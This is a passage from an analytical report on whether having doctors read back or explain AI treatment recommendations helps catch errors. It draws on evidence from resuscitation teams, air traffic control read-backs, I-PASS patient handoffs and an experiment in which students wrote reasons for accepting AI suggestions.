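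Some of the missing read-backs may not matter. In *Closed-loop communication during out-of-hospital resuscitation*, Marzuki, Rohde and colleagues found that none of the teams they studied used the full three-step exchange consistently. They suggest that teams may not always need it when the person giving an instruction can watch the response. A leader who asks for chest compressions and sees them begin already knows that the team heard the request. Trainers have tried blindfolding the leader to remove this visual confirmation, which researchers tested in *A Blindfolded Pediatric Trauma Simulation and Its Effect on Communication* and, with veterinary teams, in *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*. The veterinary trial measured compliance, meaning how often people closed the loop, so a rise wouldn't show that teams made fewer mistakes.

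People also close the loop more often in training than at work. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* compared real and simulated trauma care and found that closed-loop communication made up 3.6% of what teams said with real patients and 7.7% in simulations. The researchers suspect that teams used it more in simulations because they knew they were being watched. In both settings, team members mostly confirmed a message with "yes" or "OK" instead of repeating it. A hospital that pilots AI read-backs under observation should therefore expect fewer or less complete read-backs once the observers leave.

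*Crisis Communication for Anaesthesiologists* notes that anaesthesia teams close the loop more often when the speaker makes eye contact or uses a name. Training can help too. In *Communication patterns during routine patient care in a pediatric intensive care unit*, Ulmer, Lutz and Müller (2022) found more closed-loop communication in everyday care after a one-day simulation course.

### What surgical staff think of it

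Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, sent a questionnaire to 180 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians at a public hospital in Denver. Of the 92 who replied, 83.7% agreed that read-backs would significantly reduce spoken communication errors and improve safety.

That figure probably overstates support among the staff as a whole. The invitation came from the office of Stahel, the director of orthopaedic surgery, who had already called for more read-backs in his field. It explained the study's hypothesis in detail, and nearly half the staff didn't reply. Because the survey recorded expectations, it also can't show whether read-backs reduce errors.

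About 65% of respondents thought the surgical staff already used read-backs appropriately, although at the time the hospital used them only for critical test results. This belief may have left them with little reason to change. Resident physicians were less convinced than senior doctors and nurses that read-backs reduce errors, and were neutral on average about attending a short training session.

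Time was the most widely recognised obstacle, and 62% of respondents called it a significant barrier. Nurses felt this most strongly. At the laboratory figure of 12.8 seconds per call, a doctor who had to read back 60 AI recommendations in a shift would spend nearly 13 minutes doing it. Many respondents also thought it would be hard to decide which communications should require a read-back.

### Whether read-back catches a wrong order

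AHRQ's official guidance, *Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, treats read-back as a way to confirm that the receiver got the message and understood it. By that standard, a correct read-back of the Zosyn order would have counted as a success, even though the patient was allergic to penicillin.

Most of the research has the same focus. The 29 laboratory errors were transmission errors, and in the 88 simulated emergencies, researchers measured whether information reached the anaesthetist. El-Shafy and colleagues measured how quickly teams carried out orders. Diaz and Dawson's study and the maternity study counted errors more broadly, but neither can show how many wrong orders a read-back exposed.

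In one training study, 27 first-year resident physicians led simulated cardiac arrests with a team of actors. The actor playing an intensive care nurse deliberately read orders back incorrectly, but the orders themselves contained no planted error. The residents' average checklist score rose from 47.6 to 84.4 after training. The checklist covered the whole resuscitation, so the score doesn't show how many residents caught the nurse's mistake. The study also had no control group.

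Some communication tools involve more than repetition. *Improving team information sharing with a structured call-out in anaesthetic emergencies* (Weller, Torrie and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial of a tool in which the leader stops, tells the team about the problem, gives an assessment, a plan and priorities, and then invites ideas. *Crisis Communication for Anaesthesiologists* says that this kind of call-out improved information sharing in simulated crises. Unlike repeating the drug and dose, inviting ideas gives a colleague who knows about the allergy an obvious moment to speak.

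The simulated children's emergency in *Human factors in resuscitation* is still the closest we have to a measured rate of catching wrong orders. Staff intercepted five of nine wrong doses, but with so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. In another 21 of the 125 orders, the leader didn't specify an exact dose. The researchers didn't compare orders that staff read back with orders they didn't, so the result doesn't show whether saying a dose aloud helps people catch errors.

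## Who checks the read-back: lessons from air traffic control

A designer who wants doctors to read back AI advice has to decide who will check the read-back. Air traffic control offers unusually good evidence on how well listeners do this, because control centres record their radio traffic and researchers can count the mistakes.

### One clearance, step by step

Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, give an example from Icelandic airspace. A Lufthansa pilot asks to climb to flight level 380, or about 38,000 feet. The controller clears the aircraft only to flight level 370, but the pilot reads back "climb three eight zero", the level first requested. The controller compares this with the instruction, says "correction" and repeats 370. The pilot then correctly reads back "three seven zero".

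International rules require pilots to read back the safety-related parts of an instruction, and controllers to listen and correct any mistake. A controller who fails to correct a wrong read-back has made a *hearback error*.

### How many wrong read-backs controllers correct

In *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1994) examined about 49 hours of tape from ten US control towers, containing 8,444 substantive messages. Pilots read back 28% of the messages in full and 37% in part. They answered most of the rest with only an acknowledgement, such as "roger" or a microphone click, so the controller had no read-back to check for about a third of the messages.

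Pilots made 19 read-back errors, or about one in every 290 read-backs. Controllers corrected 12 of the 19 (63%). With so few errors, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 84%.

Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, compared the tower figure with results from other kinds of air traffic control. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, studied ten hours of tape from a centre that handles aircraft en route between airports. Pilots read back nine of 1,169 clearances and instructions incorrectly (0.77%), and eight of the nine errors involved radio frequencies.

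| Type of control | Wrong read-backs that controllers corrected |
|---|---|
| En route, 1990s | 89% |
| En route, Kansas City, 2016 tapes | 78% (7 of 9) |
| Tower | 63% |
| Approach | 60% |
| Ground | 50% |

Controllers may miss more when they are busier, but the tapes don't show what else a controller was doing at the time.

*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a later study of approach control with far worse results than these. In that study, 6% of read-backs were wrong and controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. Different ways of counting may explain much of the difference between studies. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) scored read-backs digit by digit and word by word on 51 hours of en route tape. It found wrong or transposed values in 4.0% of 3,799 read-backs,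 about five times the Kansas City rate. By its standard, only 28.7% of read-backs were complete and correct, mostly because pilots dropped words such as "point" from a radio frequency.

Prinzo and colleagues suggest that controllers may also hear harmless slips but correct only the mistakes that could affect safety or traffic flow. If so, correction rates understate how many errors controllers notice. Still, Jameel and Helmke (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, put the share of wrong read-backs that go undetected at 40–60%, so even a trained listener who knows the right answer can't be expected to catch every error.

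Listeners also often miss a wrong name. On the tower tapes, pilots answered 81 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and about half of these errors went uncorrected. Nearly all were harmless, but in one case flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway, and one crew accepted a landing clearance meant for the other. A patient's name serves the same purpose as a call sign, and a colleague concentrating on the drug and dose could easily miss a wrong one.

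### Long messages and expectations

On en route tapes from the early 1990s, pilots read back a clearance incorrectly or asked for a repeat 1–3% of the time when it had one to four items, and 8% of the time when it had five or more. The longer clearances made up only 4% of messages but 26% of read-back errors, so each was about eight times as likely as a shorter one to be read back incorrectly.

The tower tapes show little sign of this. Pilots read back at least part of 80% of the messages with nine or more items, and made no errors in those read-backs. Cardosi thinks that pilots near an airport can often predict a long instruction, or have a pen ready, so the number of items is a poor guide to how much they have to remember.

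Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to give no more than four instructions at a time, and Prinzo and colleagues advise no more than three topics. These limits don't carry over directly to AI advice, because the doctor can keep looking at the screen, but a colleague who only hears the read-back has to remember it. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues describe, pilots made a read-back error or asked for a repeat on 5% of complex clearances when the controller spoke at 156 words a minute, and on 12% at 210 words a minute. A doctor hurrying through the sixtieth read-back of the day may be just as hard to follow.

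Knowing what to expect helps a listener only when the message matches the expectation. One tower controller told a crew to change runway and land on "one six left", but the crew had been expecting the parallel runway and read back "one six right". Expectation can mislead controllers too, because more than 99% of the read-backs they hear are correct and they expect the next one to be correct.

A listener who catches one error in a read-back can still miss another. In one report, a controller told a crew to climb to 10,000 feet and turn right on leaving 3,000. The pilot read the altitudes back as "13" and "2". The controller and a trainee, working in heavy traffic, caught the wrong turning altitude but missed the 13. A colleague who stops a doctor over the wrong dose should therefore hear the whole recommendation again, including the patient's name.

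### Correct read-backs of wrong instructions

The report about the two altitudes is one of 386 that Cardosi and colleagues analysed. Pilots and controllers had sent them voluntarily to a US safety reporting system between 1991 and 1996. The researchers found 407 communication errors, 73 of which they called "hearback type II". In nearly all of these, the controller gave the wrong instruction, the pilot repeated it correctly, and the controller didn't notice the mistake. One controller meant to give a heading of 050 degrees but said 200, and didn't notice when the pilot read back 200.

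This is a content error, the kind that matters most for AI advice. The read-back gave the controller a second chance to catch it, because the number the controller heard differed from the one they had meant. Nobody knows how often controllers catch such errors this way. The 73 cases show only that the check can fail, because a controller who hears the slip and corrects it has little reason to file a report.

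Cardosi and colleagues recommend that controllers check each read-back against the flight strip, their written notes on the flight. This is better than relying on their memory of the instruction, because the strip may have the right value when the spoken instruction was wrong.

Text messages to the cockpit resemble on-screen advice more closely than spoken clearances do. Lennertz and colleagues expected them to eliminate read-back and hearback errors, since nobody repeats anything aloud, but warned that a controller could still send the wrong clearance and a pilot could misread a correct one.

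### Software that listens

Controllers miss some wrong read-backs, so engineers have tried to build software that catches them. The software transcribes both speakers, uses the call sign to pair each instruction with its read-back, and compares their meanings rather than just their words, because "two thousand" and "two zero zero zero" are the same number.

The harder problem is deciding which differences should trigger an alert. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges on the ground frequency at New York's Kennedy airport and found pilots reordering instructions and leaving out details without the controller correcting them. In one case, a pilot didn't repeat "right" before the name of a taxiway. The controller may have let it pass because a right turn was the only sensible option. The retired controllers who advised the researchers liked the idea of software that waits before sounding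 an alert, so the controller can correct the mistake first.

In HAAWAII, a European project led by the German Aerospace Center, Helmke and colleagues decided that a system would be acceptable if it detected 50% of wrong read-backs and only about 10% of its alarms were false. They expected controllers to start ignoring a system that raised too many false alarms.

That 10% is a share of the alarms, not of the correct read-backs. Suppose pilots read back 200 of 10,000 instructions incorrectly. Software that met the target would catch 100 of those errors and raise about 11 false alarms across the 9,800 correct read-backs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

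This is hard to achieve because correct read-backs far outnumber wrong ones. Helmke and colleagues worked through an example based partly on the best speech recognition then available. The software would have detected 156 of the 200 errors (78%), but it would also have misunderstood about 2.6% of exchanges, raising some 254 false alarms. About 62% of its alarms would have been false, even though it would have been right about most read-backs.

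The project's later results were better. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues report in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* that two methods combined detected 81% of the wrong read-backs in a sample of real Icelandic recordings. In trials where six controllers produced errors on purpose, the software detected 80% of them, and 11% of its alarms were false.

The share of alarms that are false would probably be higher than 11% in daily use, because trials like these usually contain far more errors than normal traffic. If half the read-backs in the trials were wrong, for example, the software must have flagged about 10% of the correct ones. At that rate, about 86% of its alarms would be false in normal traffic with 2% of read-backs wrong.

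Real errors are also too rare to train software on. According to slides from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme that funded HAAWAII, checking 2,000 exchanges produced only 87 samples. The researchers therefore created 79,000 artificial ones.

Newer systems use large language models. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that one such system classified exchanges, including kinds absent from its training data, with 91.05% accuracy and produced a proper correction for 96.63% of the faulty read-backs. The test exchanges were partly artificial, and neither figure shows how many alarms a controller would get in a normal hour.

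*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) tests language models on the same task but grades errors by their consequences. A missing heading counts against the pilot because the controller can't verify that the aircraft will fly the right track, but an "ehm" in the read-back doesn't. A hospital would need a similar distinction, since leaving out "milligrams" may be harmless, while leaving out the patient's name is not.

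### Who should listen to a read-back of AI advice?

When a doctor reads back AI advice, the listener could be a colleague, the AI itself, or a separate program that compares the doctor's words with the patient's record. There may also be no listener. The errors a listener could catch depend mainly on what information the listener has beyond the recommendation. The table applies this reasoning to the gentamicin case and is not based on a trial.

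| Listener | Doctor misreads "once a day" as "twice a day" | AI used last week's kidney result | Another antibiotic would be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Yes, if they can see the recommendation | Yes, if they know this morning's result or look it up | Yes, if they know enough and speak up |
| The AI itself | Yes | No | No |
| Separate program with the patient's record | Yes, if it also has the recommendation | Yes, if the new result is in the record | Only if someone has written a rule for it |
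| Nobody | Only if the doctor notices | Only if the doctor notices | Only if the doctor notices |

The AI is the easiest option to set up for checking read-backs, and it could catch misreadings well. But it is less able to catch errors in its own recommendation than the controller who said 200 degrees was to catch that mistake. The controller had meant 050 and could have noticed that the read-back was different. The AI's data and calculation led to 400 mg, so an accurate read-back would match its result even if the dose were wrong.

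Suppose doctors faithfully read back 500 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The AI confirms all 500, so 10% of the confirmed recommendations are wrong, the same share as before. Its confirmation therefore gives no information about whether the advice is right, although a doctor who hears "confirmed" may well feel reassured. Now suppose a colleague objects to 10 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 9 of the 450 right ones. Of the 481 that the colleague approves, 40 are wrong, or 8.3%. The share falls slightly because the colleague approves wrong advice less often than right advice.

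Running the AI a second time might expose some mistakes, since language models don't always give the same answer twice. But a second run that uses last week's kidney result will probably repeat the mistake, and a different company's model might too. If the AI fetched this morning's result before confirming, the new result could reveal the error, but the AI could have fetched it before recommending anything.

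A colleague can bring in knowledge that no computer has, such as what the patient said an hour ago. But a colleague is expensive, may be busy, and will get used to hearing correct advice, as controllers do. The flight strip suggests that the colleague should compare the read-back with the patient's chart, because comparing it with the AI's screen would catch only misreadings.

If nobody hears the read-back, or if a microphone simply unlocks the "accept" button after the right words, any benefit has to come from how speaking affects the doctor's own thinking.

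The separate program looks like the most useful automatic listener. It could compare "normal kidney function" with the latest laboratory result and flag a mismatch. But it could make the same comparison from the AI's written recommendation, before the doctor speaks. A hospital that can build this check should run it on every recommendation, whether or not it requires read-backs. Listening to the doctor helps only when the doctor's words differ from the recommendation, either because the doctor has misread it or mentions something that isn't in the record.

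Such a program would face the same problem with false alarms as the aviation software. Suppose it detected 78% of wrong recommendations and wrongly objected to 2.6% of correct ones, as in the example from Helmke and colleagues. If 10% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, about 23% of the program's alarms would be false, which doctors might tolerate. If the AI improved until only 1% were wrong, about 77% of the alarms would be false. Doctors would then have much more reason to ignore the program, even though it was just as accurate as before.

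## Choosing what must be said: lessons from patient handoffs

When a hospital doctor goes off duty, another doctor takes over responsibility for the patients in a *handoff*, or handover. The departing doctor can't recite a patient's whole record, so hospitals have had to decide what a handoff must include. Anyone designing a read-back of AI advice has to make a similar choice.

The most widely studied answer is I-PASS, a mnemonic for five parts. The table applies it to an invented patient.

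| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", who might get worse | "She's a watcher." |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened so far, and the plan | "Urinary infection that spread to the blood. She started gentamicin this morning." |
| Action list | What the next doctor must do, and when | "Check her kidney result at ten." |
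| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do about it | "If it's worse, ring the pharmacist before the next dose." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor sums up and asks questions | See below |

The doctor going off duty supplies the first four parts of an I-PASS handoff, and the doctor taking over supplies the last, the synthesis. In *Large-scale implementation of the I-PASS handover system at an academic medical centre*, Shahian, McEachern and colleagues describe synthesis as a concise read-back followed by a chance for both people to ask questions and discuss the patient.

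If the night doctor repeated all four example sentences, the day doctor would know that the message had arrived. The night doctor might instead synthesize them by saying, "So her kidneys are the main worry. I'll check the result at ten, and if it's worse she gets no more gentamicin until I've spoken to the pharmacist. Is she passing much urine?" The day doctor answers, "Not since lunch, now that you mention it," and they agree to do the blood test earlier. The question brings out a fact missing from the message, which word-for-word repetition would not have done.

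### Whether I-PASS reduces errors

The main evaluation took place on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, counted errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched patients' records and staff reports for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

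| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (harm caused by errors) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, and neither fall is likely to be due to chance. Handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4).

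Non-preventable adverse events are harms from correctly performed treatment, so better handoffs shouldn't affect them. Their rate hardly changed, which suggests that the nurses hadn't simply become less thorough at finding problems. But the study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain some of the fall, and the nurses knew which period they were working in. Errors in taking patients' histories and examining them fell from 43 to zero, which is surprising for a handoff programme and may partly reflect how people recorded or classified them.

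Medication errors made up about half of the total before I-PASS, and their small decline could be due to chance. All other errors combined fell by nearly 40%. Many medication errors happen when somebody prescribes or gives a drug, and a better handoff may do little to prevent those. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect too much from read-back for drug doses. The fall in diagnostic errors is more encouraging for AI advice, because a wrong diagnosis is a content error.

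The study can't show whether synthesis contributed to any of this, because the researchers introduced I-PASS as a bundle of changes. Resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and had access to an online module. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback. The hospitals also built I-PASS headings into their written handoff documents and ran a publicity campaign with a logo and posters. To isolate the effect of synthesis, researchers would have to give some wards the whole bundle and others the same bundle without synthesis.

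Read-back became significantly more common at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. This suggests that more read-back doesn't guarantee fewer errors, although the other three hospitals may have had too few patients for a modest improvement to be statistically significant.

### Later studies

Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the I-PASS programme to 32 hospitals, including wards for adults (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Residents reported 47% less harm from poor handoffs. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per resident per year, and those of minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3.

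This is weaker evidence than the earlier record reviews. The residents reported harm from memory, knew that their hospital had introduced I-PASS, and returned only 59% of the surveys. Several of the researchers also have a financial stake in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS, although statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Shahian's 2021 editorial, *I-PASS handover system*, discusses a trial by Jorro-Barón and colleagues in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. The units adopted I-PASS one after another in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Staff followed the handoff format more closely after the change, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without I-PASS. The confidence interval runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase,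 so the trial could have missed a useful benefit.

Parent and colleagues ran a similar trial in eight intensive care units at two US teaching hospitals. Clinicians felt poorly prepared for their shift after 7.2% of handoffs with the new method, compared with 10.2% without it. Patients' time in intensive care and on ventilators didn't change. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that staff were still following the format 18 months later, but complications and readmissions hadn't changed significantly.

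Shahian, who led the introduction of I-PASS at Massachusetts General Hospital, nevertheless calls the evidence for it "overwhelming". Shahian argues in the editorial that intensive care staff already communicate carefully, and that units waiting to adopt I-PASS may have improved early because they knew about the trial. Shahian also considers randomised trials a poor way to judge a change that depends so much on leadership and local culture.

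Careful units probably have less room to improve. But if leadership and culture matter that much, they could also explain why errors fell in the before-and-after studies. The clearest reductions in harm come from studies by the people who developed I-PASS. The bundle probably prevents some errors on ordinary wards, but it is uncertain how many, and nobody has measured what synthesis adds.

### The step that people skip

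Synthesis is also one of the parts that staff most often leave out. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes a children's unit in West Virginia where residents had included nearly every part just after I-PASS launched. Eighteen months later, the unit introduced software that arranged each patient's details under the I-PASS headings. An observer, counting diagnosis as a separate part, then recorded which parts residents said aloud for 222 patients, and for another 206 after a refresher lecture.

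| Part | Just after launch | With new software, 18 months later | After refresher lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | 97% | 13% | 13% |
| Diagnosis | 100% | 62% | 84% |
| Patient summary | 100% | 52% | 82% |
| Action list | 100% | 42% | 91% |
| Contingency planning | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Synthesis by receiver | 97% | 25% | 37% |

The figure for illness severity is misleadingly low, because the observer counted only the words "stable", "watcher" and "unstable", and not phrases like "doing well". Setting that figure aside, residents skipped synthesis most often. Tufts and colleagues suspect that residents relied too heavily on the software and felt less need to say what was already on the page. A doctor looking at an AI recommendation on a screen could easily feel the same way.

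People also perform the step more often when someone is watching. *I-PASS Adherence and Implications for Future Handoff Training* (Hughes et al., 2019) found that residents at Johns Hopkins included all five parts in more than 75% of the handoffs that senior doctors observed. In an anonymous survey, only 6 of 51 residents said they gave a synthesis in more than 75% of their unobserved handoffs. Six also said they used all five parts that often, and these must be the same six people because the five parts include the synthesis. About half the residents didn't reply, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

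When asked which part they chose to leave out, 58% of respondents named synthesis. They said it was easy to forget, took too long, or seemed redundant in simple cases. Shahian and colleagues report that at Massachusetts General, which trained more than 6,000 staff, synthesis scores were consistently among the lowest and many clinicians found the step awkward. Some services handed over by secure email, which left the receiver no natural moment to reply.

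Asking staff to include more in a handoff may make receivers less likely to sum up what they heard. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* reports that at a hospital in Dongola, Sudan, receivers summed up in 37.8% of 37 handoffs before training, but in only 2.7% of 74 afterwards. Meanwhile, the share of handoffs that included a patient summary statement rose from 10.8% to 93.2%. Perhaps staff concentrated on the new content and neglected the reply, although an audit of this kind can't show why the rate fell. By a third audit, compliance was high in nearly every area, so the drop may have been a temporary effect of learning a new routine.

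In the 32-hospital study by Starmer and colleagues, observers rated the receiver's synthesis as very good or excellent in 83% of observations after the programme, compared with 31% before it. The observers were senior doctors at the same hospitals and knew that the programme was under way. A hospital can therefore get people to restate what they have heard, at least while a senior colleague is listening. A locked "accept" button could make restating unavoidable without an observer, but it couldn't make the doctor ask about the patient's urine.

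### An AI assistant that produced the read-back

In a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, people spoke and the computer repeated the message. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (Jalilian, Barra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that the team built for handoffs from the operating room to intensive care and tested in simulations between July and October 2025. The assistant transcribed the conversation, sorted what people had said under the 38 items of the hospital's checklist, and listed any items they hadn't mentioned. The speakers could then check the resulting note, and they were well placed to do so because they knew what they had said.

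The note needed checking, because the assistant made 18 errors, about one for every ten checklist items, when two clinicians read five invented cases aloud. In one note it replaced phenylephrine with ephedrine, a different drug for raising blood pressure. In another it added "~50 mL" when the speaker had described blood loss only as "minimal". The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so current systems may well make fewer mistakes.

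Twenty medical students and residents then worked in pairs, handing over one simulated patient with a paper checklist and another with the assistant. Seeing the assistant's mistakes led them to discuss the need to verify AI output. One said, "We can't just go on auto-pilot with it." But the researchers didn't count how many mistakes the learners caught. People who have just seen several errors may also be more careful than those who have seen hundreds of correct notes.

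The study couldn't show whether the assistant improved handoffs. The learners were new to this kind of handoff and stuck closely to their scripts, so they covered nearly everything with or without the assistant. Jalilian and colleagues point out that a more complete handoff isn't necessarily a better one, and suggest measuring what the receiving clinician learns and remembers.

### Which parts of an AI recommendation to restate

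An AI program that gives advice takes the place of the doctor going off duty. It can show the first four parts of I-PASS on the screen, and the doctor receiving the advice can supply the synthesis. Some of the benefit of I-PASS may come from organising the message better, in which case a hospital could get that benefit by improving the display, without any read-back.

A component is worth saying aloud if a mistake in it would change the treatment and the doctor knows, or can quickly look up, something that would reveal the mistake. Saying it aloud helps more when doctors tend to overlook that component and no automatic check covers it. The table applies these criteria to the gentamicin recommendation. It is a proposal that no trial has tested.

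| Component | In the gentamicin case | Say it aloud? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Name | Yes |
| Action | Gentamicin, 400 mg, once a day | Yes |
| Key inputs | Newest kidney result and its date, and any allergies, read from the chart | Yes |
| Reason | Urinary infection that has spread to the blood | Yes, in a few words |
| Uncertainty | The program has no kidney result from today | Yes, if the doctor can do something about it |
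| What would change the plan | Worse kidney function | Yes, if the treatment is risky |
| Background | Age, past illnesses, the program's full justification | No, leave it on the screen |

Stating what to do next is essential, but doctors are unlikely to forget it. In Dongola, every handoff included a to-do list even before the training, while only 21.6% mentioned how ill the patient was. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at another Sudanese hospital, found an action plan in all 55 handoffs in its first round and illness severity in 40%. A read-back that covered only the drug and dose would therefore mostly repeat what the doctor was already looking at.

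The key inputs are where this recommendation goes wrong, so the doctor should read them from the chart and not from the AI's screen.

A specific doubt is more useful to say aloud than a confidence score such as "85%". A doctor who says "there's no kidney result from today" knows to look for that result, but can't tell from a percentage what to check in the chart.

Saying what would change the plan is the closest equivalent to a handoff's contingency plan. A doctor who has to say "I'd lower the dose if her kidneys got worse" may well remember that they have. But people don't always think of such conditions on their own. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, 30 participants handed over simulated patients, and 84% mentioned no possible complications for a patient with fever and low blood sodium. The program may therefore have to display the condition,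 which would make the doctor's task easier but would also make the condition easier to recite without thinking.

### Completeness and load

Every extra component takes time and may distract the doctor from the others, just as long clearances gave pilots more to get wrong. Suppose again that 50 of 500 recommendations are wrong. The table shows how many more errors each component might help catch. All the inputs are invented.

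| Component | Wrong recommendations with the fault here | Extra chance of catching it if said aloud | Extra errors caught | Seconds per read-back | Minutes spent per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Drug and dose | 10 | 20% | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Newest kidney result | 20 | 30% | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reason | 10 | 10% | 1 | 6 | 50 |
| Medical history | 8 | 5% | 0.4 | 20 | 417 |

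Saying the patient, the drug and dose, and the kidney result takes 12 seconds and helps doctors catch nine extra errors. Adding the reason and the medical history takes another 26 seconds and helps them catch 1.4 more. That gain would be cancelled if the longer recital made doctors just 16% less effective at catching errors in the first three components. Whether to add the reason alone is harder to decide. It takes 50 minutes per error caught, which is worthwhile if the errors are dangerous enough, and it also gives a listening colleague something to judge.

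Clinicians have made much the same complaint about I-PASS. *I Pass Based Handoff Pilot in a Safety Net Hospital* reports interviews with 13 hospital clinicians, many of whom found the tool burdensome or redundant. A common concern was that the handoffs were too detailed to use for every patient when only a few were actively sick. Residents in the West Virginia unit likewise said the full structure was too much for straightforward patients. Shahian and colleagues responded to similar complaints by letting services shorten the handoff for stable patients, and note that I-PASS has no required length.

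A hospital could do the same with AI advice. For low-risk recommendations, clinicians would have to say only the patient and the action aloud. If the recommendation involves a dangerous drug, they would also have to state the key inputs and what would change the plan. The hospital should judge risk by the treatment rather than by how simple the case looks, because the gentamicin case looks simple to anyone who hasn't seen this morning's result.

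The key inputs also have to fit the decision. In *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues, 2016), focus groups of emergency staff wanted the summary changed to include where the patient was likely to go next, such as home or a ward. The crucial input is kidney function for gentamicin and the patient's blood type for a blood transfusion.

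## Repeating the words, restating them or giving reasons

After choosing which components the doctor must say, a hospital has to decide how the doctor should say them. The doctor could repeat the words on the screen, rephrase them, or state why the recommendation is right.

| Demand | In the gentamicin case | What a good answer shows | How to answer without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat it verbatim | "Gentamicin, 400 mg, once a day. Normal kidney function." | The doctor read the words correctly | Read from the screen |
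| Restate it | "A full daily dose, because her kidneys can clear it." | The doctor understands the advice and how the reason supports it | Paraphrase the screen |
| Say why it is right | "It suits her kidneys, because this morning's result was…" | The doctor has evidence for the advice | Give the program's own reason |

Repeating the exact words suits drug names and numbers, because a doctor who restates 400 mg as "a full dose" leaves out the figure the listener most needs to hear. But people can repeat a sentence perfectly without understanding it.

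Restating a recommendation does require some understanding. Clinicians already ask patients to explain instructions in their own words, a method called teach-back. It works because the clinician knows the right answer and can correct a wrong one. A doctor restating an AI's advice to give a full dose may understand why healthy kidneys allow it and still not know that this patient's kidneys are failing.

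Of these demands, only asking for a reason might prompt the doctor to check the chart. In the gentamicin case, a doctor who looked up this morning's result would not be able to finish the sentence in the table. But a doctor who hadn't looked it up could still give "because her kidney function is normal" as a reason by reading it off the screen.

### Whether anyone has tested this on AI advice

No published trial appears to have tested whether people reject more wrong AI advice when they have to read it back or explain it back aloud. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants spoke their thoughts while using AI predictions of people's incomes, but the researchers used the speech to study how people reasoned, not to test whether speaking changed their decisions.

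The nearest test, reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), used writing. It was a randomised experiment in a data science course at a US university. Students had up to 20 minutes to draft a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for improving each draft. The researchers had told it to make four sound and four flawed.

Each of the four flawed suggestions had a different kind of fault: a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of the possible results, and advice to put the hypothesis after a long background section, which is the wrong structure for a proposal.

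Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion. The other group also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | Choice only (65 students) | Choice and written reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
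| Median time among the other students | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

Writing reasons raised the catch rate from 35% to 59%. The false-alarm rate went from 19% to 14%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The students became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious. The signal detection measure of this ability, calculated from the group averages, was roughly 0.5 without reasons and 1.3 with them.

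Another 62 students could accept the whole list with one click, and 32% of them did, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. Extra clicks alone apparently did little to stop people accepting everything, so a tick box beside each component probably wouldn't help much in a hospital.

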